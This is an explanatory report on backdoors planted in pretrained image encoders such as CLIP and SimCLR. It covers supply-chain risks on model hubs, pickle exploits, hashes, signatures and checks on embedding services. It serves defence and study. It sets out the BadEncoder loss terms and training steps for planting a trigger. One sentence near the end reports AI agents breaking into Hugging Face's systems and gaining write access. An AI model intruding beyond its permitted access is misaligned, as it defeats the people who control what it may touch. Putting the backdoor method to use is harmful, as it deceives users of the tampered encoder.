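# Backdoored pretrained image encoders from untrusted suppliers

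## Image encoders, backdoors and the supplier's position

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get embeddings that are close together, so other software can work from the embedding instead of the pixels. Developers build classifiers, image search and vision-language models this way. Many of them use a pretrained encoder from a supplier, because training one takes a very large image collection and a lot of computing. The supplier may be the company that trained the encoder or someone who republished it.

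The supplier of an encoder controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an image. A dishonest supplier can adjust them so that ordinary pictures keep roughly the same embeddings, while any picture with a particular mark, such as a white square in one corner, gets an embedding like that of a stop sign. A traffic-sign classifier built on that encoder will then tend to classify marked pictures as stop signs. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrated this on encoders released by Google and OpenAI. In a later lecture, *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, Gong (2023) called an insecure model of this kind a "single point of failure", since many applications may depend on it.

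### Training without labels

An ordinary image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled by hand. Encoders can do without the labels. For pictures alone the usual method is contrastive learning, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave the version that Jia and colleagues later used for most of their own encoders, SimCLR. From each of N pictures in a batch, SimCLR makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N copies into embeddings, and a small extra network (the projection head) maps each embedding to a vector z. For two copies i and j of the same picture, the loss is

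$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the loss weighs the most confusable copies. Lowering the loss pulls the two copies of one picture together and pushes the other 2(N−1) copies in the batch away. The colour distortion matters because crops of one photograph share their colours, so without it the network can match them on colour alone and learn little else. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. A linear classifier on the embeddings of the widest SimCLR network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matching a ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained on the labels from the start.

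Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N(N−1) mismatched combinations. The vector for a picture of a yield sign therefore ends up near the vector for the words "yield sign".

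Neither procedure uses a fixed list of classes, so the encoder has no "stop sign" output to which a supplier could attach a mark. The supplier has to manipulate the embeddings instead.

### Two ways of building on an encoder

A user who has labelled pictures for a task runs them through the encoder, collects the embeddings and trains a small classifier on them. Jia and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons. The encoder's own weights stay frozen throughout. (A user can also go on training those weights, which is known as fine-tuning.)

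The other way needs a text encoder like CLIP's but no labelled pictures. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a truck", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The resulting zero-shot classifier assigns a picture to the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. Accuracy depends a lot on the task. With CLIP's untampered encoder, Jia and colleagues measured 94.60% zero-shot accuracy on STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, they measured 29.83%, even with sentences reworded for traffic signs. A classifier trained on embeddings from the same encoder reached 82.36% on GTSRB.

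In both arrangements, the classifier receives only the picture's embedding. If the encoder gives a marked picture the embedding of a stop sign, even a well-trained classifier that no one has tampered with will label it a stop sign.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The term backdoor for this kind of hidden behaviour goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described a network that performs well on the user's own test pictures but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property that the attacker chose. This property, called the trigger, may be a sticker, a patch of pixels or a change too faint to see. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks a target class, the answer that every triggered picture should produce. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which exploit flaws in a network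 that nobody has tampered with. An attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the model, while one who plants a backdoor can choose the pattern.

Researchers judge an attack by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class.

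Suppose a traffic-sign task has 1,000 test pictures, 40 of them stop signs, and the target class is "stop sign". A classifier built on the original encoder labels 820 pictures correctly, a clean accuracy of 82.0%. One built in the same way on the tampered encoder labels 815 correctly, or 81.5%. Jia and colleagues call this second figure "backdoored accuracy", but it is the same measurement. With the white square added to all 1,000 pictures, the classifier on the tampered encoder labels 970 of them "stop sign", an attack success rate of 97.0%.

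The user can measure clean accuracy with an ordinary test set and will find a drop of half a point. Measuring the attack's success rate requires the trigger, which only the attacker has.

### The baseline success rate

In the same example, the classifier built on the *original* encoder might label 45 of the 1,000 marked pictures "stop sign", a success rate of 4.5% without any attack. Most of those 45 would be real stop signs, because the definition counts every marked test picture, including those that already show the target class. The rest would be mistakes, some perhaps caused by the white square covering part of the picture.

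A balanced ten-class task should have a baseline near 10%, and Jia and colleagues found 10.38% on STL10. On SVHN, which contains house-number digits from Google Street View, the baseline was 37.53% with "one" as the target class. The table lists their figures for several encoders as percentages.

| Encoder | Task and target class | Clean accuracy before tampering | Baseline success rate | Success rate after tampering |
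|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR10 | GTSRB, "priority sign" | 81.84 | 2.79 | 98.64 |
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR10 | STL10, "truck" | 76.14 | 10.38 | 99.73 |
| SimCLR, trained on CIFAR10 | SVHN, "one" | 58.50 | 37.53 | 99.14 |
| SimCLR, trained on STL10 | SVHN, "one" | 55.35 | 46.11 | 97.64 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | SVHN, "one" | 72.55 | 32.28 | 99.93 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN, "one" | 70.60 | 20.79 | 99.99 |
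| CLIP, zero-shot classifier | SVHN, "zero" | 11.73 | 53.55 | 100.00 |

Jia and colleagues attribute the high SVHN baseline to class imbalance, because "one" is the most common digit in the set. That can only be part of the explanation, since four of the rows share the same digit and test pictures but have baselines ranging from 20.79% to 46.11%. The two highest baselines belong to the least accurate classifiers, and in those two experiments the white square covered about a tenth of the picture, compared with a twentieth in the others. A weak classifier probably predicts the most common digit when part of the picture is covered. The zero-shot row is stranger, because its classifier is barely more accurate than picking one of ten digits at random, yet it labels more than half of the marked pictures "zero" even when the encoder has no backdoor.

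The CIFAR10 encoder's success rates on GTSRB and SVHN are both about 99%, but the tampering added 96 percentage points on GTSRB and only about 62 on SVHN. This difference matters even more when evaluating a defence. A repair that lowers the success rate for "one" on SVHN to 38% has removed essentially the whole effect of the backdoor. On GTSRB, the same 38% would mean that the trigger still redirects about a third of the signs.

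### Two kinds of attacker

Jia and colleagues consider two suppliers who might plant a backdoor in a clean image encoder by training it further. The first is the provider that trained the encoder and shares it with customers. This provider can use the original training images to plant the backdoor. The second is a third party who downloads someone else's clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. This attacker may not have the original training data and would then have to use other unlabelled images.

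Lacking the pretraining data is a small handicap for a third party, at least in the CLIP experiments. Jia and colleagues were in that position because they had no access to CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. They used the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, a public collection of tiny photographs, and still got success rates above 99% on all three tasks they tried, with both trained and zero-shot classifiers. Both kinds of attacker also need at least one picture of the target class, which they can find on the internet.

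Neither attacker can touch the user's labelled data or interfere with the training of the downstream classifier. Most earlier backdoor attacks on classifiers needed one or the other, and a zero-shot classifier has no training to interfere with. A user who guards the data and trains the classifier in-house is therefore still exposed. The attack works only if the user takes the encoder from an untrustworthy source and somebody later gets the trigger into the images that the finished system processes.

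Altering an encoder's weights is a different attack from poisoning its training data. A poisoner plants images or captions where an honest provider will collect them, and never handles the encoder. Gong's lecture describes one such attack, PoisonedEncoder, which needs no trigger. When poisoned images made up 1% of the training set, downstream classifiers misclassified particular images in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the task.

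### From BadNets to the latent backdoor

Backdoor research has treated the supplier as a possible attacker from the beginning. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who either pays someone to train a model or downloads one from a public repository. The malicious trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and trains as usual. For a detector of US traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

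Reusing the network for a new task weakened the backdoor considerably. Gu and colleagues kept the network's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on Swedish signs. Accuracy was then 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on marked ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore still caused extra errors, but it no longer led to a class the attacker had chosen. Amplifying the trigger-sensitive neurons by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on marked pictures and 68.3% on clean ones.

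Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, identified the difficulty with these attacks: they tie the trigger to the final classification layer, which the user replaces. Their latent backdoor ties it to features inside the network instead. The attacker starts from a pretrained "teacher" model and retrains it on pictures of the target class together with labelled pictures of other classes from the same or a similar task. The attacker then searches for an effective trigger pattern (random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs) and adjusts the weights until pictures with the trigger produce the same features at a chosen inner layer as pictures of the target class. Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original output layer, which removes the target class from the list of outputs, and publishes the model with advice on which layers to freeze.

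The backdoor becomes active when a user builds a "student" model that includes the target class. Yao and colleagues measured attack success rates of 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. They describe the students' clean accuracy as comparable to that of models without the backdoor, which is true for three of the tasks. On faces, however, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which a careful user might well notice. The attack also depends on the user leaving the relevant layers frozen.

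The latent backdoor's other limitation is that it needs labelled data. Jia and colleagues stress that it needs a large amount, but the experiments of Yao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount can be enough. On faces, four pictures for each non-target class gave a 100% success rate. The harder requirement is probably that the attacker must know the user's task well enough to gather labelled examples from that task or a similar one.

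Jia and colleagues tried the latent backdoor on a SimCLR encoder, using one picture of the target class and up to half of the task's test pictures from the other classes. The best success rates were 24.16% on SVHN, 12.77% on STL10 and 12.63% on GTSRB, against baselines of 37.53%, 10.38% and 2.79% for the same encoder. They call these results "suboptimal", which understates how weak they are, since only the GTSRB rate is clearly above its baseline. However, Jia and colleagues developed a competing method, BadEncoder, and Yao and colleagues had used 45 to 50 pictures of the target class in most of their own tests of the latent backdoor. In the same comparison, BadEncoder's success rate was above 98% on all three datasets, with one picture of the target class and no labelled data from the task.

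## Getting an encoder from a model hub or an embedding service

Users can download an encoder's weights from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where companies and individuals publish models. They can also send images to a supplier's server and receive embeddings, an arrangement known as encoder-as-a-service. A downloaded encoder stays the same until the user replaces it, so the user can take time to examine it. Customers of a service never see the encoder's weights, and the supplier can change the encoder without telling them.

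### Who publishes the encoders that people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and ranked a large version of OpenAI's CLIP fourth among all models, with 2.1% of downloads. The ranking excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's release, because automated software keeps fetching old models without really using them. The choice of filter strongly affects the ranking. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which used the hub's own metadata for about two million models, ranked an image classifier called Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection first, but that model is not in the all-time top ten in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

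Usage is concentrated enough to make Gong's "single point of failure" a realistic worry. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, those that made the weekly top 200 at least once, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for the 200 most downloaded models alone, which is probably a garbled version of this result.)

Many people also download a model from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, repackage or quantize other people's models (quantizing stores the weights at lower precision to save memory). Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one of the ten most downloaded was a smaller CLIP model in ONNX, a file format that works across software frameworks. Anyone who uses a converted copy of OpenAI's CLIP has to trust both OpenAI and whoever converted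 it. Most intermediaries are presumably honest, but they have the same opportunity as the republishing attacker Jia and colleagues describe.

### Checking the account

Before downloading an encoder, the user can check who owns the account. A familiar company name is weak evidence of ownership. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that case, a security researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face organization under a targeted company's name. Company employees found the account, believed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher had full read and write access.

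The researcher fooled the company's own staff, who should be harder to fool than an outsider looking for an encoder. A link from the company's website to the hub account is much better evidence that the company runs the account than the account's name is.

### What the download contains

An encoder on a hub is usually a folder of files, and the weights take up most of the space. One configuration file lists the network's layers and their sizes, and another gives the preprocessing settings, such as the size to scale each picture to. An encoder from the CLIP family often comes with its text encoder. Some folders also contain Python code that builds the network. Most have a model card, but the publisher writes it, and the user has no particular reason to believe what it says.

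The weights file can contain code too. PyTorch, the most common framework for this kind of work, has traditionally saved weights with a Python module called pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer follows as it loads the file. One type of instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. An attacker can therefore insert instructions that import Python's "exec" function and give it a program to run. In Hugging Face's demonstration the program only prints a message, but it could also steal passwords or alter the encoder's weights in memory after the user has checked the file.

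### What malware scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a change. A file that passes gets an "ok" badge, and the hub shows a warning if any file looks unsafe. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The Hugging Face hub runs several scanners. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for malware in general but misses pickle exploits. A separate scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Imports alone can be misleading, since some harmless models also contain code. A scanner from the security company JFrog therefore examines the code and tries to work out whether it is malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Another, from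 Protect AI, covers exploits in pickle files, Keras files and some other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on that company.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* dates the company's scanning partnership with Hugging Face to October 2024, and the title gives the total as 4 million models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, instead report 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, which seems the more careful description.

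CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found at least two models on the hub that had evaded detection and linked to malicious web shells, programs that give an intruder remote control of a server. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) says that people who download models from public hubs have "little to no protection" against malicious files. Trail of Bits was presenting its own scanner, so it had a reason to stress the gap, but Hugging Face also warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

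### Why a safe file format is not enough

The usual fix for pickle's security problem is safetensors, a format that stores arrays of numbers with their names and dimensions. It has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so loading the file cannot start a hidden program. When both versions are available, safetensors is the safer choice.

However, a backdoor of the kind that Jia and colleagues plant changes only the values of the encoder's weights. The layers and the number of weights in each stay the same, but a weight of 0.0132 may become 0.0135. Safetensors stores the altered values like any others. A malware scanner has nothing to match, because the file contains no program and no individual weight is malicious. Changed values are also weak evidence of tampering, because honest fine-tuning changes them in the same way.

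The word "backdoor" in a scan report can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. "Backdoor" is one of the database's three main threat categories, and it refers to hidden changes to a network's architecture, the set of operations it performs, that produce manipulated outputs when a trigger appears. A scanner can look for an extra operation but cannot detect a backdoor that changes only the weights, so an encoder with no backdoor warning may still have one in its weights.

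Users can also lose the protection of a safe format by turning on "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets Hugging Face's Transformers library run Python code from the model's repository. Nguyen and colleagues found projects that turned this setting on in the same line that loaded a flagged model.

Public warnings generally seem to have a limited effect. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in code across 5,040 GitHub repositories. However, a mention in code does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the most mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. The next most common was an ordinary text classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, which appeared in 449 repositories even though the scanners had flagged its pickle file. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

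### What a checksum proves

A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher lists. If they match, the user has the same file that the publisher hashed.

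Checking an encoder's hash is useful only if the listed hash comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. A malicious republisher can upload an altered encoder and list the hash of that altered file, so the user's check will succeed. The user should therefore take the hash from the original developer's website or official repository.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a tool that can sign models of any format and size. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first stable version in April 2025. In June, OpenSSF (2025) published a specification for model signatures, to which Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and others contributed.

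Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a publisher signs a model and how a user checks the signature. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. To check the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

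The user has to say who that publisher is. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the model, the signature, a claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. If the user copies the identity from an impostor's page, the impostor's signature will pass. As with the checksum, the user needs an independent source for the identity the real developer signs with.

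A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the signing identity signed the files. Google (2025) promised more, saying that signatures let users verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". But a republisher can sign a model that someone else created, and a developer can sign a model with a backdoor in it. Hugging Face says that signed uploads on its hub guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

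Signatures make attackers easier to catch. Google (2023) pointed out that a tampered model will either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. That risk may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it will have less effect on someone with a throwaway account. Google also wanted to combine signatures with SLSA, a specification for recording how a piece of software was produced. Such a record could list the data and code that went into an encoder, although the user would still have to trust whoever made the record.

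A signature also protects only the files it covers. Publishers commonly sign the weights but not the accompanying code and metadata, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concluded that an attacker can still change the model's behavior by altering the unsigned files. Signing the entire release would have prevented the attack in that paper, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. An image encoder's preprocessing settings would be an obvious thing to sign.

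Publishers have started to sign their models on at least some hubs. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated signing. It is much less clear that users check the signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcement at the point where a server downloads a model "remains manual". Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no sign of provenance verification in any of the recurring code patterns. Checking is evidently not routine, although their method picks out common patterns and could have missed a few careful projects.

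### Comparing a copy with the original

Suppose a user finds a copy of CLIP in a stranger's repository, downloads OpenAI's own release, and finds that the two weights files have the same hash. The stranger cannot have planted anything in the weights. The copy is as safe as OpenAI's release, and the user might as well use that release.

If the hashes differ, the stranger may have tampered with the weights, or may only have converted them to another format, which changes the hash even if every weight stays the same. The user can check by loading both files safely and comparing the weights, which a full-precision conversion should leave unchanged. Quantization changes nearly all of them by small amounts, which makes the comparison harder. In that case, it is simpler for the user to quantize the original release with the same software and settings and use the result.

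Comparing the two encoders' embeddings of ordinary pictures is a poor way to check for a backdoor, because the tampering barely changes those embeddings and the user does not know the trigger.

None of this helps if the original developer is the attacker. The official release then contains the backdoor, so its hash will match, its signature will be valid, and no clean version exists to compare it with. Scanners will find no malicious code because the backdoor is in the weights. The same is true if an intruder alters the weights at the developer's company before anyone signs them.

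Access to the training data would give outsiders something to investigate, though it would not rule out a backdoor, since a developer could add one after the ordinary training. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A user who doubts the original developer has to inspect the weights for signs of a backdoor, which is much harder than comparing two files.

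### Using an encoder through a service

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in encoders, describes a business model in which a provider puts its encoder on a cloud server and sells access to it.

The customer of an embedding service can check that the connection leads to the right company and that the embeddings work well for the task. The customer can check little else, because they have no weights file to scan, hash or compare with an earlier release. The supplier could publish a hash of its encoder, but the customer has no ordinary way to confirm that the server is using that encoder.

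The supplier can also replace the encoder between calls, often for innocent reasons such as an upgrade or a switch to a cheaper version. But a dishonest supplier could pass a customer's initial evaluation with a clean encoder and then switch to a backdoored one. It could also treat one customer differently from the rest, since each request normally includes an account key. Or it could leave the weights unchanged and have other software on the server replace the embedding of any picture that contains the trigger.

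A downloaded encoder cannot change in these ways, so a user who tests one knows that the tested weights are the ones in use. A test of a service shows only how the service behaved at the time.

### A simple check with fixed test images

Customers can at least find out whether the encoder has changed. On the first day, the customer sends a set of test images and saves the embeddings. At intervals, the customer sends the same images again and calculates the cosine similarity between each new embedding and the saved one:

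$$s_t(x) = \frac{e_0(x) \cdot e_t(x)}{\lVert e_0(x) \rVert \, \lVert e_t(x) \rVert}$$

Here e₀(x) is the saved embedding of picture x and e_t(x) is the one the service returns at time t. If the encoder has not changed, their similarity should be almost exactly 1. It may fall slightly short because different processors round numbers differently. The customer can estimate this noise by sending every picture several times on the first day. If the lowest similarity between repeated calls is 0.9998, for instance, the customer might set the alarm to go off below 0.9995.

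A newly trained encoder will set off the alarm immediately, even if it is just as accurate, because its embeddings are arranged differently. The alarm doesn't show whether the cause is an upgrade or an attack, so the customer should ask the supplier what happened and test the application again. An unexplained alarm is much more informative if the supplier announces new versions in advance.

The check cannot detect a backdoor that was there on the first day, because the saved embeddings came from the backdoored encoder. Every later comparison will give a similarity of 1, since the encoder has not changed.

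The check may also miss a backdoor that the supplier adds later. None of the test images carries the trigger, so the check can detect the tampering only if it also changes the encoder's output for ordinary pictures. If those changes are smaller than the noise that the customer has to tolerate, the check will miss them. If the supplier leaves the weights alone and intercepts only pictures with the trigger, the output for ordinary pictures does not change.

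A supplier might also use the altered encoder only some of the time. Suppose it handles a random 1% of calls, and its embeddings are different enough to be detected. The chance that all 100 test images go to the clean encoder is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sending 500 images reduces this to less than 1%. If the supplier instead switches to the altered encoder for two hours at a random time of day, a customer who runs one quick check every 24 hours has about a one-in-twelve chance of catching it.

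Finally, the supplier might recognise the test. A hundred identical pictures that arrive every morning are easy to spot, and the server could answer them with saved embeddings. The customer can make this harder by saving embeddings for 10,000 pictures on the first day, then sending a different hundred on each of the next 100 days, mixed in with normal requests. To check whether the supplier treats customers differently, the customer can send the same pictures through a second account that the supplier cannot easily connect with the first, or compare results with another customer. Matching embeddings would show that both accounts were treated the same for those pictures, but pictures with the trigger might still be treated differently.

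A customer who wants to catch images that contain a trigger has to screen inputs while the system is running. Some screening methods need only the embeddings, so they can work with an embedding service as well as a downloaded encoder.

### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

None of the incidents or surveys described here documents an attacker distributing an image encoder with backdoored weights to real users. The malicious models that ReversingLabs found relied on pickle files, and the fake company account collected other people's models. Jia and colleagues made the tampered versions of Google's and OpenAI's encoders in their experiments. OpenAI's AI agents gained write access to source code when they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, but no outside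 forensic team had confirmed this when noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) appeared.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Hub scanners look for code and suspicious architectures, and a user whose system misread a few marked pictures would probably assume these were ordinary errors.

The checks that are available depend on who the attacker is and how the encoder reaches the user.

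| Attacker | Route | Available checks | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who hides code in the model's files | Hub | Malware scans; safetensors; refusing to run the repository's code | New exploits that evade the scanners, if the user loads pickle files |
| Impostor with a company's name | Hub | Link from the company's own website; signature checked against an independently confirmed identity | Everything, if the user takes the identity from the impostor's page |
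| Third party who republishes an altered encoder | Hub | Hash or weight-by-weight comparison with the original release | Quantized copies are hard to judge; any backdoor already in the original |
| Intruder who replaces files on the hub | Hub | Publisher's signature; hash from a source outside the hub | Files that the signature or hash does not cover |
| Original provider | Hub | Inspection of the weights | Scans, hashes and signatures do not reveal the backdoor |
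| Provider of the service | Encoder-as-a-service | Fixed test images over time and across accounts; screening of incoming images | The test images miss a backdoor present from the start, or one that barely affects ordinary pictures |

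## How a supplier plants a backdoor in the weights

BadEncoder, an attack published by Jia and colleagues in 2021, plants a backdoor by training a clean encoder a little further. Its code is public, and several later attacks build on it. The attacker first chooses a task, a target class and a trigger. In the default experiment, the task was classifying the STL10 photographs of animals and vehicles, the target class was "truck", and the trigger was a white square in the lower right corner.

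The attacker also needs at least one picture of the target class, called the reference input, and a shadow dataset of ordinary pictures, which need no labels. The attacker then trains the encoder to give every picture with the white square an embedding close to that of the reference input. If a user's classifier labels the reference input as a truck, it will probably label the marked pictures as trucks too.

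### The three loss terms

Let f be the clean encoder and f′ the attacker's altered copy. Let r be the reference input, x a picture from the shadow dataset D, and x ⊕ e that picture with the trigger e pasted in. Let s be cosine similarity. With one task, one target class and one reference input, the attack has three loss terms.

The trigger term compares marked pictures with the reference input:

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

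This term falls as the marked pictures and the reference input move closer together. However, it does not control where they meet. The encoder could move the reference input towards the marked pictures instead, and a classifier might then stop recognising it as a truck. The reference term prevents this by holding the reference input near its original embedding:

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

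The clean-picture term does the same for the unmarked pictures in the shadow dataset, so that classifiers built on the encoder stay accurate:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

A classifier that the user trains on the altered encoder can adapt to small shifts in the embeddings, but a zero-shot classifier cannot, because its sentence vectors come from a text encoder that the attacker leaves unchanged. Jia and colleagues give this as their reason for preserving the original embeddings of clean images.

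The attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the three:

$$\min_{f'} \; L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the reference term and the clean-picture term, and both default to 1. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so with these defaults the total cannot fall below −3.

### How the training runs

At the start f′ is an exact copy of f. The reference term and the clean-picture term are therefore already close to −1, and nearly all the room for improvement is in the trigger term. Each training step then goes as follows:

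1. The attacker's software takes a batch of 256 pictures from the shadow dataset and pastes the trigger onto a copy of each.
2. It runs the marked copies, the unmarked pictures and the reference input through f′. It also runs the unmarked pictures and the reference input through f, whose weights never change.
3. It calculates L from these embeddings.
4. It works out how each weight in f′ affects L and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L.

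One pass through a shadow dataset of 50,000 pictures takes about 195 steps. Jia and colleagues made 200 passes to plant the backdoor, compared with 1,000 to train the clean encoder. Half as many would have been enough, since the attack success rate was 99.79% with 100 passes.

At each step, the reference term used a randomly altered version of the reference input, so f′ had to keep many variations of the picture near the original embedding. The attack also froze the parameters of the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. This was probably to stop those layers from adapting to the marked pictures, which make up about half of what f′ processes during the attack.

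### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the shadow dataset contains one picture, of a bird. The clean encoder puts the reference truck at (1, 0) and the bird at (0, 1). It ignores the white square, so the marked bird is also at (0, 1). The embeddings of the marked bird and the truck are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 and L₀ is 0. Training has not yet changed any embeddings, so L₁ and L₂ are both −1 and the total loss is −2.

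Training moves the marked bird to (0.98, 0.20) and leaves the truck and the unmarked bird where they were. The marked bird's similarity to the truck is now about 0.98, and the total loss is about −2.98.

A user trains a linear classifier on the altered encoder. The classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first and outputs "truck" if the result is positive and "bird" if it is negative. The truck scores 1 and the unmarked bird scores −1, so the classifier gets both right. The marked bird scores 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so the classifier labels it a truck. The marked bird would have scored −1 on the clean encoder.

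In this example, the marked bird's embedding could be anywhere within 45 degrees of the truck's and the classifier would still label it a truck. A zero-shot classifier with sentence vectors at (1, 0) for "truck" and (0, 1) for "bird" would make the same mistake, because the marked bird's similarity is 0.98 to "truck" and 0.20 to "bird".

Training could also lower the trigger term in ways that would ruin the attack. The table compares the losses.

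| What moves | Marked bird | Unmarked bird | Truck | L₀ | L₁ | L₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2.00 |
| Marked bird only | (0.98, 0.20) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.98 | −1 | −1 | −2.98 |
| Truck only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.00 |
| Both birds | (0.98, 0.20) | (0.98, 0.20) | (1, 0) | −0.98 | −1 | −0.20 | −2.18 |

Training a real network can easily move both birds together by mistake, because the two pictures share about 90% of their pixels and a change in the weights that moves one tends to move the other. The only way to get near −3 is for the encoder to learn to react to the white square itself.

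### Removing one term at a time

Jia and colleagues tested what each term contributes by leaving it out. They used their encoder trained on CIFAR10, with STL10 as the task. Before any tampering, the classifier's clean accuracy was 76.14% and the baseline success rate was 10.38%.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| Trigger term (L₀) | 76.48 | 9.48 |
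| Reference term (L₁) | 75.85 | 59.15 |
| Clean-picture term (L₂) | 50.08 | 9.09 |

Without the trigger term, the attack's success rate stays near its baseline, because the two remaining terms only penalize changes to the encoder.

Dropping the reference term weakens the attack less than the example suggests. In the example, moving the truck would give a loss of −2.00 on the two remaining terms, slightly better than the −1.98 for moving the marked bird, so the attack would fail. In the experiment, the attack still worked on more than half of the pictures. The clean-picture term probably kept the reference input's embedding partly in place, because CIFAR10 contains thousands of other trucks whose embeddings had to stay where they were.

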